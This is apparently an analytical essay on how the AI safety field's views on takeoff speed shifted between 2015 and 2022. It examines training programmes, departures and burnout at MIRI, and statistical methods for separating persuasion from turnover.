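MIRI was training newcomers by 2015, when it held six summer workshops and the first MIRI Summer Fellows programme, which lasted three weeks (Bourgon, 2016, *2015 in review*). The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, ran the programme for MIRI, interviewing applicants and charging nothing to those it invited. In 2016, 14 people attended, including undergraduates, startup founders and assistant professors, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap*. The programme reached its fifth year in 2019. If the other years were about as large as 2016, it had offered about 70 places by then.

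Participants divided their time between reasoning exercises and MIRI's own research problems. The 2019 notice, *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, invited applications from mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers, and offered them a grounding in "the MIRI perspective on AI safety". It did not mention takeoff, but the MIRI researchers they worked alongside generally expected a fast one. MIRI also exposed people to other views. Its 2016 colloquium with FHI drew more than 50 people from 25 institutions, with speakers including Christiano and Russell.

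The 2015 Summer Fellows programme produced one full-time and two part-time MIRI researchers. MIRI's research team grew only from three people to six that year, and the field had perhaps 22 to 45 technical researchers, so a few recruits could affect the average view. If the programme changed the balance of opinion on takeoff, it probably increased support for the view that takeoff would be sudden.

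### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp began in April 2018 with ten days on Gran Canaria. According to Linda Linsefors and a fellow organiser (2018), 32 people applied, and the organisers invited all of them to interview. They accepted 25, four of whom could not come.

The camp's organisers wanted people who already accepted the case for alignment research, and did not try to convince anyone else. The camp had no teachers. Participants proposed projects and formed teams around the most popular ones. Topics could include agent foundations, machine-learning safety and policy. MIRI helped pay for the event, and Christiano funded one team to continue its work afterwards, so the camp had support from both sides of the takeoff dispute.

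At least two participants changed their career plans toward AI safety, but many of the others were junior researchers or had already decided to enter the field. Arb Research's later *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* followed 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp but published something afterwards, not counting their camp project. After excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, the evaluators found eight who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

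Arb Research also surveyed about 249 participants from every camp, some of whom may have attended after 2022, but only 24 replied. Four called the camp pivotal in their move to alignment research, while eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. The camp's organisers had commissioned the evaluation, and one of Arb Research's co-founders was among the alumni who credited the camp with their move. Even so, the evaluators warned that the camp attracted people who were already interested and might have entered the field without it.

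According to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's listing for the 2026 camp, *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, alumni have held 43 jobs in AI safety. That total covers many years after 2022, and one person may have held several of the jobs.

### AGI Safety Fundamentals

AGI Safety Fundamentals grew out of a conversation in November 2020 between Ngo and Dewi Erwan, who ran the course for the group EA Cambridge. They tested it from January to March 2021 on ten leaders of local AI safety groups, who could then lead discussions in later rounds. About 260 people applied for the second round, in summer 2021, and 168 got places. The organisers looked for applicants who fitted the course's intended audience, and the number of discussion leaders limited how many they could take. They later acknowledged that vague questions on the application form had led to inconsistent decisions.

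In 2022 the AI alignment course accepted 342 of 450 applicants, according to a summary of *2022 AI alignment course*. Of those accepted, 18 were working on AI safety when the course began. BlueDot Impact, which took over the course, later reported in *2022 AI alignment course impact* that 123 were. It estimated that only 20 of the additional 105 would not have been working in the field without the course, though the course may have helped the other 85 enter sooner.

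The estimate of 20 depends on the organisers' judgement of what people would otherwise have done, and they had an interest in showing that their course worked. Yet they attributed about four-fifths of the increase to people who would have joined anyway.

### What the syllabus assigned on takeoff

The course outline from late 2021, *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, covered takeoff mainly in the third week, on how AI might cause a catastrophe. Two of that week's four core readings bear directly on the dispute:

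- **Six pages by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012), about 15 minutes:** They argue that AI progress will at some point speed up dramatically, in what they call an intelligence explosion.
- **Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), about 20 minutes:** He describes two ways in which humanity could lose control of AI. In both, catastrophe could come before any intelligence explosion.

The other two readings covered ways AI systems might deceive people during training and the range of work on alignment. Newcomers therefore met both sides of the takeoff debate, but the two readings on it took only about 35 minutes of the roughly 12 hours of core reading over the seven main weeks. A participant could also accept everything in both readings, because Christiano's essay presents a different danger and does not make his case for gradual progress.

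Ngo's 2022 syllabus, *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, kept both core readings and offered much more of the argument as optional reading. Participants could read an overview of Christiano's dispute with Yudkowsky, Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds*, and an exchange of essays in which the two disagreed about how hard alignment would be. They could also read Hanson's argument that the economy might move to a new pattern of growth and double every few weeks. Ngo noted that the two sides were closer than they might seem, because Christiano also expected self-improving AI to cause incredibly rapid growth eventually.

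An earlier version may have given the sudden view more prominence. The undated *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, which another group adapted from the Cambridge syllabus, required Yudkowsky's essay on optimisation and the intelligence explosion but made *Takeoff Speeds* optional. It also required an essay on how interactions among many AI systems and companies could cause a catastrophe without any one system becoming far more capable than the rest. The other group may have changed the readings, so the list is uncertain evidence of what the first participants read, but it shows that Ngo's choices reached people who never took his course.

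The syllabus's slant was much clearer on research methods. In late 2021, it included at least three hours of core reading on training AI systems from human data and feedback and on breaking hard tasks into parts that people can check. MIRI's research agenda got 55 minutes, in a week shared with research on how neural networks work. By 2022, agent foundations shared its week with AI governance and career advice. A course with this balance would probably produce more people who wanted to do machine-learning research, whether or not it changed their views on takeoff.

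### The bootcamp and the mentoring programme

The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, which Redwood Research first ran in January 2022, taught machine-learning skills to people who wanted to do safety work. It therefore had fewer opportunities than a reading course to change their views on takeoff, but it may have made it easier for them to enter the parts of the field that needed those skills.

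SERI MATS, a mentoring programme from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, began around the end of 2021. Longterm Wiki reproduces the announcement of the programme's second round, in summer 2022. Participants spent four weeks studying part-time online, two weeks on a trial research project, and then eight weeks with a mentor in Berkeley. The programme paid $6,000 for completing the first two stages.

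MATS mentors, including Evan Hubinger, Beth Barnes and John Wentworth, each set their own selection questions. Applicants could choose a mentor whose outlook they shared, and mentors could prefer applicants who reasoned as they did. Across many mentors, this could reproduce the existing mix of views among senior researchers, even if nobody asked applicants about takeoff. MATS also expected applicants to know the material in AGI Safety Fundamentals, which gave Ngo's syllabus some influence over who could enter. At the end of 2022, both MATS and the bootcamp were too new for a count of their graduates' careers to mean much.

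Participants moved from one programme to another, so adding up places would overstate the number of newcomers. The *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* describes a course in machine learning and safety from which 63 students graduated. About 29% of the course's participants had already taken AGI Safety Fundamentals or something similar, and 66% had read a book on AI safety.

### Applying, being admitted and being taught

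Suppose that 40% of researchers already in the field expect a gradual takeoff. Before a course begins, 60% of its applicants and 65% of those admitted expect the same, and by the end 75% of its graduates do. Of the 35-point difference between the graduates and the field, 20 points would come from who applied, five from whom the organisers admitted, and only ten from changes of view during the course.

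As with the labs, separating these effects would require asking applicants about takeoff before admission and asking participants again later. It would also require surveying the rejected applicants again, because views can change over the same months for other reasons. If the share expecting a gradual takeoff rose by four points among rejected applicants, the course could account for only about six points of the participants' ten-point rise. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the rejected applicants might have been less informed or more settled in their views from the start.

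The more applicants a programme accepts, the less its admissions decisions can change the mix of views among participants. AGI Safety Fundamentals accepted 76% of its 450 applicants in 2022. If half of the applicants expected a gradual takeoff, admitting all of them would have raised their share among those accepted to only 66%. Rejecting other applicants at twice the rate would have raised it to 55%. The first AI Safety Camp accepted 78% of applicants. In both programmes, the views of those who applied probably mattered more than the organisers' choices.

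After the summer 2021 round of AGI Safety Fundamentals, the organisers asked participants how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety, and how likely they had been before the course. The average likelihood they reported rose from 57.5% to 68%. On the danger from AI, 42% said they were more concerned than before, 5% said they were less concerned, and 49% reported no change. If the course affected the field's pessimism, it more likely increased than reduced it, even though much of the field was supposedly becoming less gloomy.

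Only 83 of the 168 participants completed this survey, and people who had enjoyed the course may have been more likely to reply. The organisers asked both career questions at the end because they thought applicants might exaggerate their interest to get a place, but this meant participants had to remember how interested they had been earlier. The organisers had no equivalent answers from rejected applicants.

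Comments from two participants are persuasive examples of the course changing beliefs, though neither concerns takeoff. One wrote that without the course they would not have come to appreciate OpenAI's style of safety research, as opposed to MIRI's. The other, from the first round, had assumed that any superintelligent AI would pursue large-scale goals, and learned only from one of the readings that this was not logically necessary. When this participant noticed that a later syllabus no longer required a reading on the question, Ngo changed the list again.

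*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports on 61 people who answered a survey about AGI Safety Fundamentals. The vast majority planned to seek a job, internship or fellowship, and many intended to read more or to start, continue or finish a doctorate or other degree. Only two planned to seek funding. The analysis reports no question about takeoff, and people who planned to look for a job may not have found one.

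The organisers of Alignment Jams, which are short research events, commented on the analysis and offered to share anonymised answers about participants' attitudes to AI safety before and after two events. They also had a survey in which 70 people said which arguments had convinced them about AI risk. These records are closer to what is needed to test the teaching, but the organisers did not mention takeoff or rejected applicants in their comment, and they shared the data only on request.

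### Which programmes came early enough

If most of the field already expected a gradual takeoff by 2018, AGI Safety Fundamentals, the bootcamp and MATS began too late to create that majority, though they could have strengthened it. AI Safety Camp and Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship both began in 2018, too late to explain a change that people had noticed in the summer of 2017. Of the programmes here, only MIRI's were running early enough to have contributed to the change, and they taught people to work on MIRI's problems.

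The later programmes matter more if the shift continued after 2020. McAleese put the field at roughly 400 technical and non-technical researchers in 2022. The 105 people who entered it after that year's AGI Safety Fundamentals course could have made up at most about a quarter of that total, and less if some found jobs later. If 80% of the 105 expected a gradual takeoff and 60% of everyone else did, they would raise the share of the field expecting one from 60% to about 65%. But the organisers estimated that 85 of the 105 would have entered the field anyway. Unless the course also changed the entrants' views, the 20 it brought in would account for less than one of those five percentage points.

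## Who left, burned out or stopped publishing

AI safety organisations often announced whom they hired or trained but seldom counted the people who left. MIRI is the most useful case because its researchers were unusually pessimistic and generally expected a fast takeoff. If many of them left, both views would have become rarer. MIRI also publicly described its growth and later contraction.

### MIRI's growth and contraction

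MIRI (2017) announced that it would explore new research directions while continuing its work on agent foundations, and planned to hire about ten more research staff over the next two years. Hiring began slowly, with two people added by MIRI's 2018 fundraiser, and *2018 in review* (2019) reported a gain of three. In December 2019, MIRI (2019) reported a gain of eight, with a ninth person due in February. That would bring the research team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial, up from about 11 two years earlier. MIRI expected to add around ten more by the end of 2021.

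Most of MIRI's expansion was meant for its new research directions. AI companies usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which adjusts it in many small steps until it performs well. MIRI thought systems built this way would be too opaque to align, and wanted new foundations that researchers could understand from the start. It wrote much of its experimental software in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers.

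A year later, MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as saying that this project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares was unsure whether it failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory, but he thought the work was going too slowly given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Some staff were leaving for other jobs because MIRI was moving away from the research that suited them. Others stayed to try to rescue the project or start different experiments. MIRI did not say who was leaving or how many.

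MIRI later described 2021 and 2022 as years when it reduced its research ambitions and reconsidered its strategy. Its spending fell about 30%, from a peak of $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. In his 2022 list, McAleese estimated that MIRI had 6% of technical researchers, or about 14 people, while MIRI had hoped to have about 30 by then. McAleese was estimating from outside, so the difference between his 14 and MIRI's own count of 20 only roughly indicates how many people left.

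MIRI was also still taking people on. According to *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience*, Kwa started there in September 2022 on a new team of three, and two people from the MATS mentoring programme joined them around January.

Losses on this scale could have had only a small direct effect on the field's average view. If 80 of a field's 200 researchers expect a sudden takeoff and six of those 80 leave, the share expecting one falls from 40% to 38%. The people MIRI never hired may matter about as much. If MIRI had brought in ten newcomers with that view, and nobody had left, the share would have risen to 43%.

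### Agent foundations after 2020

In the December 2020 statement, MIRI said it was scaling back the directions it had begun in 2017, which it had pursued alongside agent foundations. Some readers mistakenly thought it had given up on agent foundations. MIRI also highlighted two new pieces of foundational work in the statement. Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" were a mathematical way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism" was a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside all of one's hypotheses.

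The misreading is understandable because MIRI's *2018 Update* presented the new directions as another way to approach the problems MIRI had always worked on. Both programmes aimed at what MIRI called deconfusion, which means understanding a topic well enough to think about it without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares warned that anyone unexcited by MIRI's earlier theories would probably not be excited by the new work. Someone who uses "agent foundations" to mean all research into the basic nature of agency could therefore reasonably say that MIRI had abandoned its preferred approach to the subject.

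By 2022, Yudkowsky and Soares were no longer focusing on alignment research themselves. A MIRI employee said the two thought MIRI's existing projects were progressing too slowly to make a difference in time. The employee added that other researchers there were still pursuing some of the older programmes. Counting all of MIRI's theorists as leavers after 2020 would therefore exaggerate the field's losses.

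### Where former MIRI staff went

Four people who left MIRI during the period are easy to trace:

- **Luke Muehlhauser** stepped down as executive director in 2015, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He went to GiveWell, which then housed Open Philanthropy.
- **Jessica Taylor** was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, and later worked on forecasting AI progress.
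- **Andrew Critch** had left by December 2020, when a newsletter from MIRI mentioned a result from "his time at MIRI". He had moved to CHAI, and the same newsletter linked to his comparison of research areas by their relevance to existential safety.
- **Buck Shlegeris**, who had helped run MIRI's recruitment workshops, went on to Redwood Research.

Muehlhauser, Critch and Shlegeris changed employers but stayed in or close to the field, like the researchers who left OpenAI for Anthropic. It is less clear whether Taylor left, because forecasting AI progress may not count as working mainly to prevent a catastrophe.

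Such a list favours people who changed employers within the field, because their names keep appearing in its publications. A programmer who returned to an ordinary software job would be much harder to notice. MIRI had recruited several people who could do that, including former Google engineers. The unnamed staff who left around the end of 2020 may have included more people who quit AI safety altogether.

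The reasons for leaving are even harder to establish. MIRI attributed the 2020 departures to its change of research direction. Taylor describes her time there at length in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), but does not give a single reason for leaving. She disagreed with MIRI's leaders about how soon human-level AI would arrive and how secretive researchers should be. The other three have made no known statement connecting their move to a belief about takeoff.

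### Publishing less without leaving

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. Soares, who wrote the announcement with colleagues, worried that a better theory of alignment might also help others build more powerful AI, and it was hard to know in advance which ideas would. He and other researchers had found that this worry made them avoid some lines of thought, and that they thought more freely in closed sessions. He also doubted that half-finished ideas would help outsiders much, and wanted staff to spend their time on research instead of explaining it.

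MIRI expected its policy of keeping most research private to make it harder to attract researchers and donors, and to reduce the useful criticism it got from outside. It was willing to accept less influence. Soares thought most work motivated by concern about advanced AI was already some form of outreach, and that MIRI could contribute more by working directly on the alignment problem. He expected MIRI's ideas to spread quickly once they were clear enough. Two years later, the main project had largely failed, and the policy was still in place.

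A group that publishes less loses influence in public debate, even if all its members stay in the field and keep their views. Suppose that 40 of a field's 100 researchers expect a sudden takeoff, and that everyone publishes two essays a year. If 20 of the 40 stop publishing, the group's share of the essays falls from 40% to 25%. Someone who follows the field through its essays might think that many researchers had changed their minds or left, although none had. If newcomers then adopt the view they encounter most often, the field's average view will start to change too.

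After Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds*, readers may have moved toward the gradual view partly because they saw no detailed rebuttal, as one forum contributor suspected. The publication policy cannot fully explain why MIRI did not publish one. MIRI announced the policy nine months after Christiano's post, and it covered research results, not opinions about takeoff. But Soares also wrote that MIRI was no longer making it a priority to explain its thinking, which would have made a long public reply less likely. Taylor remembered MIRI becoming very secretive by 2017, before it announced the policy.

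MIRI continued to publish. In 2018 it released *Embedded Agency*, a long explanation of the problems its theorists were studying. In 2019 two of its researchers and three co-authors published an influential paper on how a trained AI system could acquire goals that its developers never intended. Yudkowsky debated Christiano at length in 2021. MIRI's newsletter went on hiatus in July 2022 (Harlan 2024, *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*), but Yudkowsky published two of his bleakest and most widely discussed essays that year. A MIRI employee explained in 2022 that the organisation was trying to share more of its thinking, partly because Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had research projects that seemed a better use of their time. The two had thus partly withdrawn from research just as they became more prominent in public debate.

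Secrecy at MIRI also kept at least one less alarmed view out of the debate. Taylor thought human-level AI was further off than MIRI's leaders did, and wanted to publish an estimate of when it would arrive. Colleagues discouraged her because they feared serious public discussion would make AI arrive sooner. Her account is one person's recollection from several years later, but it suggests that the silence also affected people who were less worried.

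Researchers can also stop discussing a subject because it becomes unfashionable. In 2020, someone who had gone to FHI to look for new problems related to the treacherous turn wrote that it was now "almost taboo" to admit to working on anything other than the most effective way of reducing AI risk. They thought the field had made it socially unacceptable to study more distant problems, where success was less predictable. They attributed the change partly to published rebuttals, but also to well-funded organisations that wanted tangible progress, the influence of effective altruism, and new graduates who found highly theoretical work unrewarding.

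The treacherous turn is one of the steps in Bostrom's argument that depend on a sudden jump in ability. If researchers who worried about it felt pressure to choose more practical subjects, the view that such a jump would happen would have appeared in fewer papers even if they still held it. But the researcher did not claim to have been driven out, and thought the shift toward practical work was good for the field overall.

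### Burnout and despair

Nobody appears to have surveyed burnout among AI safety researchers between 2015 and 2022. The evidence consists of personal accounts, which come disproportionately from people with something striking to report.

Taylor's account is the most detailed. She joined MIRI in 2015 instead of taking a job at Google, and found the research great fun at first. In early 2017 she noticed that more people, including MIRI's leaders, expected human-level AI soon. Researchers were told not to ask one another about their projects, and she came to feel that solving the alignment problem was uniquely her responsibility. She developed severe scrupulosity, an obsessive fear of doing wrong. In October 2017 she had a psychotic break, which also involved psychedelic drugs, and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She was then severely depressed for months. She knew of at least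 three other psychiatric hospitalisations in the surrounding social circle, and at least one of those patients had also worked at MIRI for a significant time.

MIRI's role in these breakdowns is disputed. A psychiatrist who replied to Taylor blamed most of them on a separate group that recruited from the same circle and encouraged drug use and distrust of institutions. He admitted he lacked hard evidence for all of his claims. A former employee of both MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality did not have a very good experience at either, but blamed ordinary workplace problems. Taylor did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or academia.

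Her account is good evidence that working on AI risk in a close community that believed time was short could put people under extreme strain, but it cannot show how many researchers left for this reason. The strain she describes also came from short timelines, secrecy and a sense of personal responsibility, so someone who expected a gradual takeoff within ten years could have felt the same strain.

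*Retrospective 12 [sic] months since MIRI* describes a milder kind of demoralisation. In it, a former contractor recounts the end of a MIRI project and no longer knowing what sort of research would help to make AI safe, or how to find out. Such confusion might lead someone to give up, or to move to a new approach and a different employer.

The best-known expression of despair in the field is Yudkowsky's essay of 1 April 2022, in which he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". In a reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish summarised Yudkowsky as claiming that humanity was very likely doomed because alignment was extremely hard and nobody had a plausible plan. In Ladish's summary, Yudkowsky concluded that people should try to increase the log odds of survival, and could do so by thinking of their work as helping humanity to die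 with more dignity.

Humanity's odds of survival are its chance of surviving divided by its chance of not surviving, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% increases the log odds about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, because each change roughly doubles the odds. A researcher who measures progress in log odds can consider a project worthwhile even if humanity will almost certainly die anyway.

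The essay may therefore have been an attempt to keep pessimists working, which is how *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* interprets it. People who see no decent chance of success often do nothing, so a pessimist might quit alignment research and become depressed or spend a large technology salary on short-term pleasures. A goal they can still achieve might prevent this.

Ladish, however, found the proposed mindset "demotivating and depressing", though he accepted the first two claims for the sake of argument. He preferred an expression from card games, in which losing players "play to their outs" by acting as if they will draw a card that can still save them. Another reader wrote that the essay had brought them to tears, but noticed that some people seemed to cope well with the idea of doom. Others were unsure whether it was an April Fool's joke. A MIRI employee explained that the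 title and the answer to the final question were jokes, that the rest was Yudkowsky's sincere view, and that MIRI did not require its researchers to share his outlook.

Critics also complained that Yudkowsky considered nearly all other alignment research hopeless without telling the people doing it what to do instead. That could plausibly have driven some researchers out, but the reactions express distress and disagreement and don't mention resignations. The essay also appeared too late to explain the shift toward the gradual view.

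### Did pessimists leave at a higher rate?

Burnout and despair could have made the field less pessimistic by removing its most worried members. But people who conclude that the risk is small have less reason to keep working on it than people who think it grave, so the field would have become more pessimistic if many sceptics left.

In *Skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Nuño Sempere is uneasy about high risk estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. One of several reasons he gives is that selection effects shape which arguments people discover and distribute. For example, people convinced of the danger may spend years developing and spreading arguments for it, while the unconvinced do something else. He does not measure this effect.

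Scepticism does not always lead people to leave. One forum contributor doubted that AI would arrive very soon, and expected developers to do most of the productive safety work once they were building the relevant systems. The contributor still spent much of their time reading and writing about AI risk, because with stakes so high, work that would probably help somewhat seemed worthwhile.

The two kinds of departure also attract different amounts of attention. Suppose a field has 50 pessimists and 50 others. Five pessimists burn out, and some write painful essays about it. Ten of the others quietly lose interest and take jobs elsewhere. Pessimists now make up 45 of the remaining 85 researchers, or 53%, so the field has become slightly more pessimistic. Someone who read only the essays would probably conclude that it had become less pessimistic.

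Departures from MIRI cannot settle the question either, because so many people there were pessimists to begin with. If 18 of its 20 researchers were pessimists and six left at random, we would expect five or six of the leavers to be pessimists. So even if most former MIRI researchers thought catastrophe likely, that would not show that pessimists were more likely to leave than others. To show that, we would need to know how many people of each view worked across the field and how many of each group left, and nobody recorded either number.

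Individual cases give little support to the idea that pessimists left at a higher rate. Taylor, the former researcher who has written most fully about leaving, had longer timelines than MIRI's leaders. Yudkowsky and Soares, two of the field's most prominent pessimists, stayed at MIRI throughout the period and became more pessimistic. In 2014 Soares reportedly thought there was only a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. A colleague recalled that he became more hopeful after a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where he was impressed by how cooperative and well informed some key people seemed. He lost that hope when the political situation worsened and he decided these people understood less than he had thought.

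None of those reasons concerned the speed of takeoff, and pessimists' departures would not necessarily have made the gradual view more common. Suppose half of a field expects a sudden takeoff, and ten pessimists leave. If five of them expected a sudden takeoff, the field is still evenly divided. If all ten did, as might happen when the leavers all come from MIRI, the sudden view becomes less common. If all ten instead feared a gradual loss of human control, as Christiano did, the sudden view becomes more common.

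## Calculating how much was persuasion and how much was turnover

Economists face a similar problem when an industry's average productivity rises. Existing firms may have improved, or better firms may have opened while worse ones closed. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) gives a formula that separates these effects. It works equally well for the share of a research field that expects a gradual takeoff.

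### The formula

At the start of a period, the field consists of stayers and leavers. If gradualists are people who expect a gradual takeoff, the field's average is the share of gradualists among the stayers, adjusted for how much the leavers differ from them:

*start average = stayers' start share + leavers' weight × (leavers' share − stayers' start share)*

The leavers' weight is the fraction of the starting field that will leave. At the end, the field consists of stayers and joiners, and the joiners' weight is the fraction of the final field that is new:

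*end average = stayers' end share + joiners' weight × (joiners' share − stayers' end share)*

Subtracting the start average from the end average gives the formula:

*change = (stayers' end share − stayers' start share) + joiners' weight × (joiners' share − stayers' end share) + leavers' weight × (stayers' start share − leavers' share)*

Here is an invented field that grows from 50 people to 300:

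| Group | People | Gradualists at the start | Gradualists at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 40 | 14 (35%) | 24 (60%) |
| Leavers | 10 | 1 (10%) | – |
| Joiners | 260 | – | 195 (75%) |
| Whole field | 50, then 300 | 15 (30%) | 219 (73%) |

The field's share of gradualists rises by 43 points. Among the stayers, the share rises from 35% to 60%, which contributes 25 points. The joiners are 87% of the final field and 15 points more gradualist than the stayers, so they contribute 13 points. The leavers were 20% of the original field and 25 points less gradualist than the stayers at the time, so their departure contributes 5 points. By this formula, persuasion accounts for 25 of the 43 points, or 58%.

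### The same change by headcount

A count of people gives a very different answer. If the final field of 300 had kept the original share of 30%, it would have had 90 gradualists. It has 219, which is 129 more:

- **Joiners:** At 30%, the 260 joiners would have included 78 gradualists. They include 195, which accounts for 117 of the 129, or 39 points.
- **Leavers:** At 30%, the 40 stayers would have started with 12 gradualists. They started with 14 because the people who left were mostly not gradualists. This accounts for two of the 129, or 0.7 points.
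- **Persuasion:** The number of gradualists among the stayers then rose from 14 to 24. This accounts for the remaining ten, or 3.3 points.

Persuasion now accounts for only 8% of the change. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, used this kind of split to study whether topics in about 23,000 English-language works of fiction changed because writers took up new subjects or because new writers replaced old ones. Turnover had the larger effect, and new writers arriving had almost twice the effect of old ones leaving.

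The two answers differ because the field grew so much. Both calculations use the 25-point shift in the stayers' views, but the headcount multiplies it by the stayers' share of the final field, only 13%, while Melitz and Polanec's formula counts it in full. The choice of formula matters much less in a population whose make-up changes slowly. *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* (2026) splits the decline in American support for laws against interracial marriage into the effects of changing opinions, changing generations and an interaction between them, which was negligible. The same split applied to the invented field, with the original 50 as one group, gives an interaction of −26 points, because the people whose views changed became a much smaller part of the field.

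Melitz and Polanec compared their formula with two older ones. Griliches and Regev's method compares every group with the midpoint between the field's start and end averages, here 51.5%. Foster and colleagues' method compares every group with the start average. All of these methods divide the same 43 points:

| Method | Stayers | Joiners | Leavers | Stayers' part of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
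| Melitz and Polanec | 25.0 | 13.0 | 5.0 | 58% |
| Griliches and Regev | 14.3 | 20.4 | 8.3 | 33% |
| Sobchuk and Beheim | 3.3 | 39.0 | 0.7 | 8% |
| Foster and colleagues | 0.0 | 39.0 | 4.0 | 0% |

Some stayers changed their minds. The result is zero because Foster and colleagues' method also subtracts an amount for the stayers' shrinking weight, which here exactly cancels their change of view.

With real data, the choice of formula can reverse the apparent effect of newcomers. Output per worker in Slovenian manufacturing rose by about 50 points, on a logarithmic scale, between 1995 and 2000. New firms lowered the increase by 2.3 points according to Melitz and Polanec's formula, but raised it by 4.1 or 9.9 points according to the older formulas. The results differ because the new firms were more productive than the average firm in 1995 but less productive than the surviving firms in 2000.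 Similarly, people who joined AI safety could have been more gradualist than the field was in 2015 but less gradualist than the people who stayed were in 2022.

Melitz and Polanec considered the older methods biased. They imagined an industry of identical firms that all improve at the same rate, while some close and identical new ones replace them. The replacements don't affect the industry's growth, so a good formula should attribute none of it to them. This argument is strong if we want to know whether newcomers differed from the people already there, but it matters less if we want to know how many of today's gradualists once believed something else.

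### Which question each figure answers

Both calculations so far use only the joiners' views at the end of the period. Suppose 55% of the joiners, or 143 people, were gradualists when they arrived, and the number rose to 195 while they worked in the field. Adding those 52 changes of mind to the stayers' ten gives 62 of the final 300 people, or 20.7 points, so persuasion inside the field now accounts for 48% of the change.

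The 58%, 8% and 48% compare what happened with different imaginary histories:

| Figure | Question | Result in the imaginary history |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | How much would the average have moved if the field had consisted only of the stayers? | A rise from 35% to 60%, or 25 points |
| 8% | How much smaller would the rise have been if the stayers had kept their original views? | The field ends at 69.7%, 3.3 points lower |
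| 48% | How much smaller would the rise have been if nobody had changed their view while in the field? | The field ends at 52.3%, 20.7 points lower |

The stayers' 25-point rise is the relevant figure for judging whether the arguments for gradual takeoff moved experienced researchers, while the headcount figures are more useful for explaining why most of the final field is gradualist. Saying only that "58% of the shift was persuasion" would be misleading, because readers could infer that most of the 219 gradualists had once disagreed, when the net change among the stayers was ten people.

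### Firebaugh's method

When public opinion shifts, sociologists want to know whether people changed their minds or younger generations replaced older ones. They seldom have repeated interviews with the same people, but the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh developed a method that needs only repeated surveys of different people. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller 2021) explains and applies this method.

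The method uses regression to estimate how opinion varies with a person's birth year and the survey year. Multiplying the survey-year effect by the number of years between the first and last surveys gives the change within generations. Multiplying the birth-year effect by the change in the population's average birth year gives the effect of replacement.

Between 1973 and 2018, the share of Americans who considered same-sex relations "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% to 58.3%. Kranjac and Wagmiller attributed 57.9% of the change to shifts within generations and 37.0% to younger generations replacing older ones. The two need not add up to 100%, because the method assumes straight-line trends. An average can also stay nearly steady while persuasion and turnover push it in opposite directions. From 1973 to 1991, replacement added 4.8 points and changes within generations subtracted 4.6.

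For AI safety, the calculation could use the year someone entered the field instead of their year of birth. Two surveys with the same question about takeoff, for example from 2016 and 2021, would be enough even without tracking individuals, as long as both recorded when each respondent entered.

The main difficulty is that researchers may leave because of their views. *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* uses a similar method, and one of its listed assumptions is that people enter and leave each group for reasons unrelated to their opinions. That is more plausible for a generation than for the staff of an organisation that changes its research direction. In the invented field, a survey of everyone who had entered before the start would show 30% gradualists at first and 60% later. Under Firebaugh's method, the whole 30-point rise would count as change within the group, but five points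 of it came from the ten departures.

A second difficulty is that any two of experience, year of entry and year of survey determine the third. If newcomers always arrive impressed by the sudden scenario and become less so with experience, the method cannot fully distinguish this from a real change in the field's opinion. Kranjac and Wagmiller acknowledged the same problem with age, whose effect is mixed into both components of their results.

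### What the headcounts allow

Nobody knows the real shares of gradualists, but headcounts limit how many stayers there can have been. Todd's figures are 30 technical researchers in 2017 and 100 in 2022, so at most 30% of the 2022 field can have been stayers from 2017. McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* puts the 2022 number at roughly 300, which lowers the limit to 10%, and its range of 99 to 558 gives limits from 30% down to 5%. The field would reach these limits only if none of the original 30 had left.

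The 10% limit is probably too strict, because Todd counted more narrowly than McAleese. McAleese's own list of organisations gives a limit of 16% (39 of 237) if each organisation grew steadily.

These limits restrict how much the stayers' changes of mind can have moved the field's average, with everyone counted equally:

| Stayers in the 2022 field | If gradualists among them rose from 35% to 60% | If gradualists among them rose from 35% to 100% |
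|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.5 points | 19.5 points |
| 16% | 4.0 points | 10.4 points |
| 10% | 2.5 points | 6.5 points |

No one has shown that the field's average rose by as much as 40 points between 2017 and 2022. If it did, persuasion of the people already there in 2017 could not explain most of the rise. Rapid growth also does not prove that newcomers changed the average. If joiners had the same mix of views as stayers, the average would have changed only as much as persuasion changed it, even if the field grew tenfold.

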